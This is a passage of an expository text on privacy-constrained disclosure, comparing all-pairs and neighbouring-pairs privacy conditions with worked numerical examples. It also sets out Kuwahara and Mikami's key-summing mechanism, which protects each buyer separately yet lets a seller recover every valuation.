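| 1 | 60% | 80% | 80% |
| 1.5 | 74% | 84% | 90% |
| 2 | 90% | 87% | 95% |
| 3 | 100% | 90% | 100% |

When e^ε is at least 2, a retailer that never looks at ethnicity does better than one that uses its privacy allowance for a noisy report of it. Finding the best two-stage signal for a given decision requires solving a transport problem for each possible first stage and then choosing among the first stages, which Xu and Zhao describe as computationally demanding.

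By their definition, publishing the forecast outright is dominated, because a "yes" only doubles the odds of A, and the retailer could add a hint so that they triple instead. A retailer that cares only about the forecast has no reason to add the hint. Some undominated signals reveal more about the secret than the recipient needs, so a publisher who dislikes any leakage should compare them with less informative ones.

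### Secrets with several components

The choice between the all-pairs and the neighbouring-pairs condition also arises when the secret has several components, such as ethnicity and religion. It affects only the first of the two stages, where it determines how much beliefs about the combination of components may change. The second stage reveals nothing about the components, separately or together.

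Suppose each of the two characteristics is either present or absent, all four combinations are equally common, and e^ε = 3. The forecast is "yes" for 10 per cent of people with neither characteristic, 30 per cent of people with one, and 50 per cent of people with both. Under the neighbouring-pairs condition the retailer may publish the forecast, because changing one characteristic changes the probability of "yes" by a factor of at most 3 and that of "no" by a factor of less than 2. Under the all-pairs condition the retailer may not publish it, because a "yes" makes the odds that a person has both characteristics rather than neither 5 times as high. The retailer can comply by publishing "yes" for 16.7 per cent of people with neither characteristic instead of 10 per cent, which lowers the supplier's accuracy from 100 to 98.3 per cent.

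With a database of a thousand people, the all-pairs condition ruled out useful statistics. Here the loss is less than two percentage points, and there is more reason to want the condition because the components describe one person and often go together. If ethnicity and religion always coincided, a "yes" would multiply the odds on ethnicity alone by 5, just as the neighbouring-pairs condition protected each twin only at 2ε. Liu's weights allow conditions between these two. In Liu's example, a signal that helps distinguish HIV from good health can count as more harmful than one that distinguishes a fever from good health. The neighbouring-pairs condition in effect gives a weight of zero to every pair that differs in more than one component.

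A third possibility is to protect each component separately and ignore their combinations, which can leave people with no real protection. Kuwahara and Mikami (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Disclosure and Welfare*, consider a platform that knows what each of several buyers would pay for a good. Its public signal must be independent of each buyer's valuation. The platform turns each valuation into a *key*, a number that is uniform between 0 and 1, adds the keys, and publishes only the part of the sum after the decimal point. If two buyers have keys of 0.3 and 0.9, the sum is 1.2 and the platform publishes 0.2. Whatever one buyer's key is, the other's makes every published number equally likely, so the signal reveals nothing about either buyer alone.

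The seller then asks the buyers for their valuations. After the second buyer answers, the seller subtracts 0.9 from 0.2, adds 1 because the result is negative, and recovers the first buyer's key, 0.3, which it uses to set the first buyer's price. It uses the first buyer's answer in the same way to recover the second buyer's key and set the second buyer's price. No buyer gains by lying, because a buyer's answer never affects their own price. Kuwahara and Mikami prove that every division of the gains from trade that is possible without the privacy requirement is also possible with it, including the one in which the seller gets all the gains.

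This signal violates both the all-pairs and the neighbouring-pairs conditions at every finite ε when they are applied to the full list of valuations. If the second buyer's key stays at 0.9 and the first buyer's changes from 0.3 to 0.4, the published number changes from 0.2 to 0.3 with certainty.
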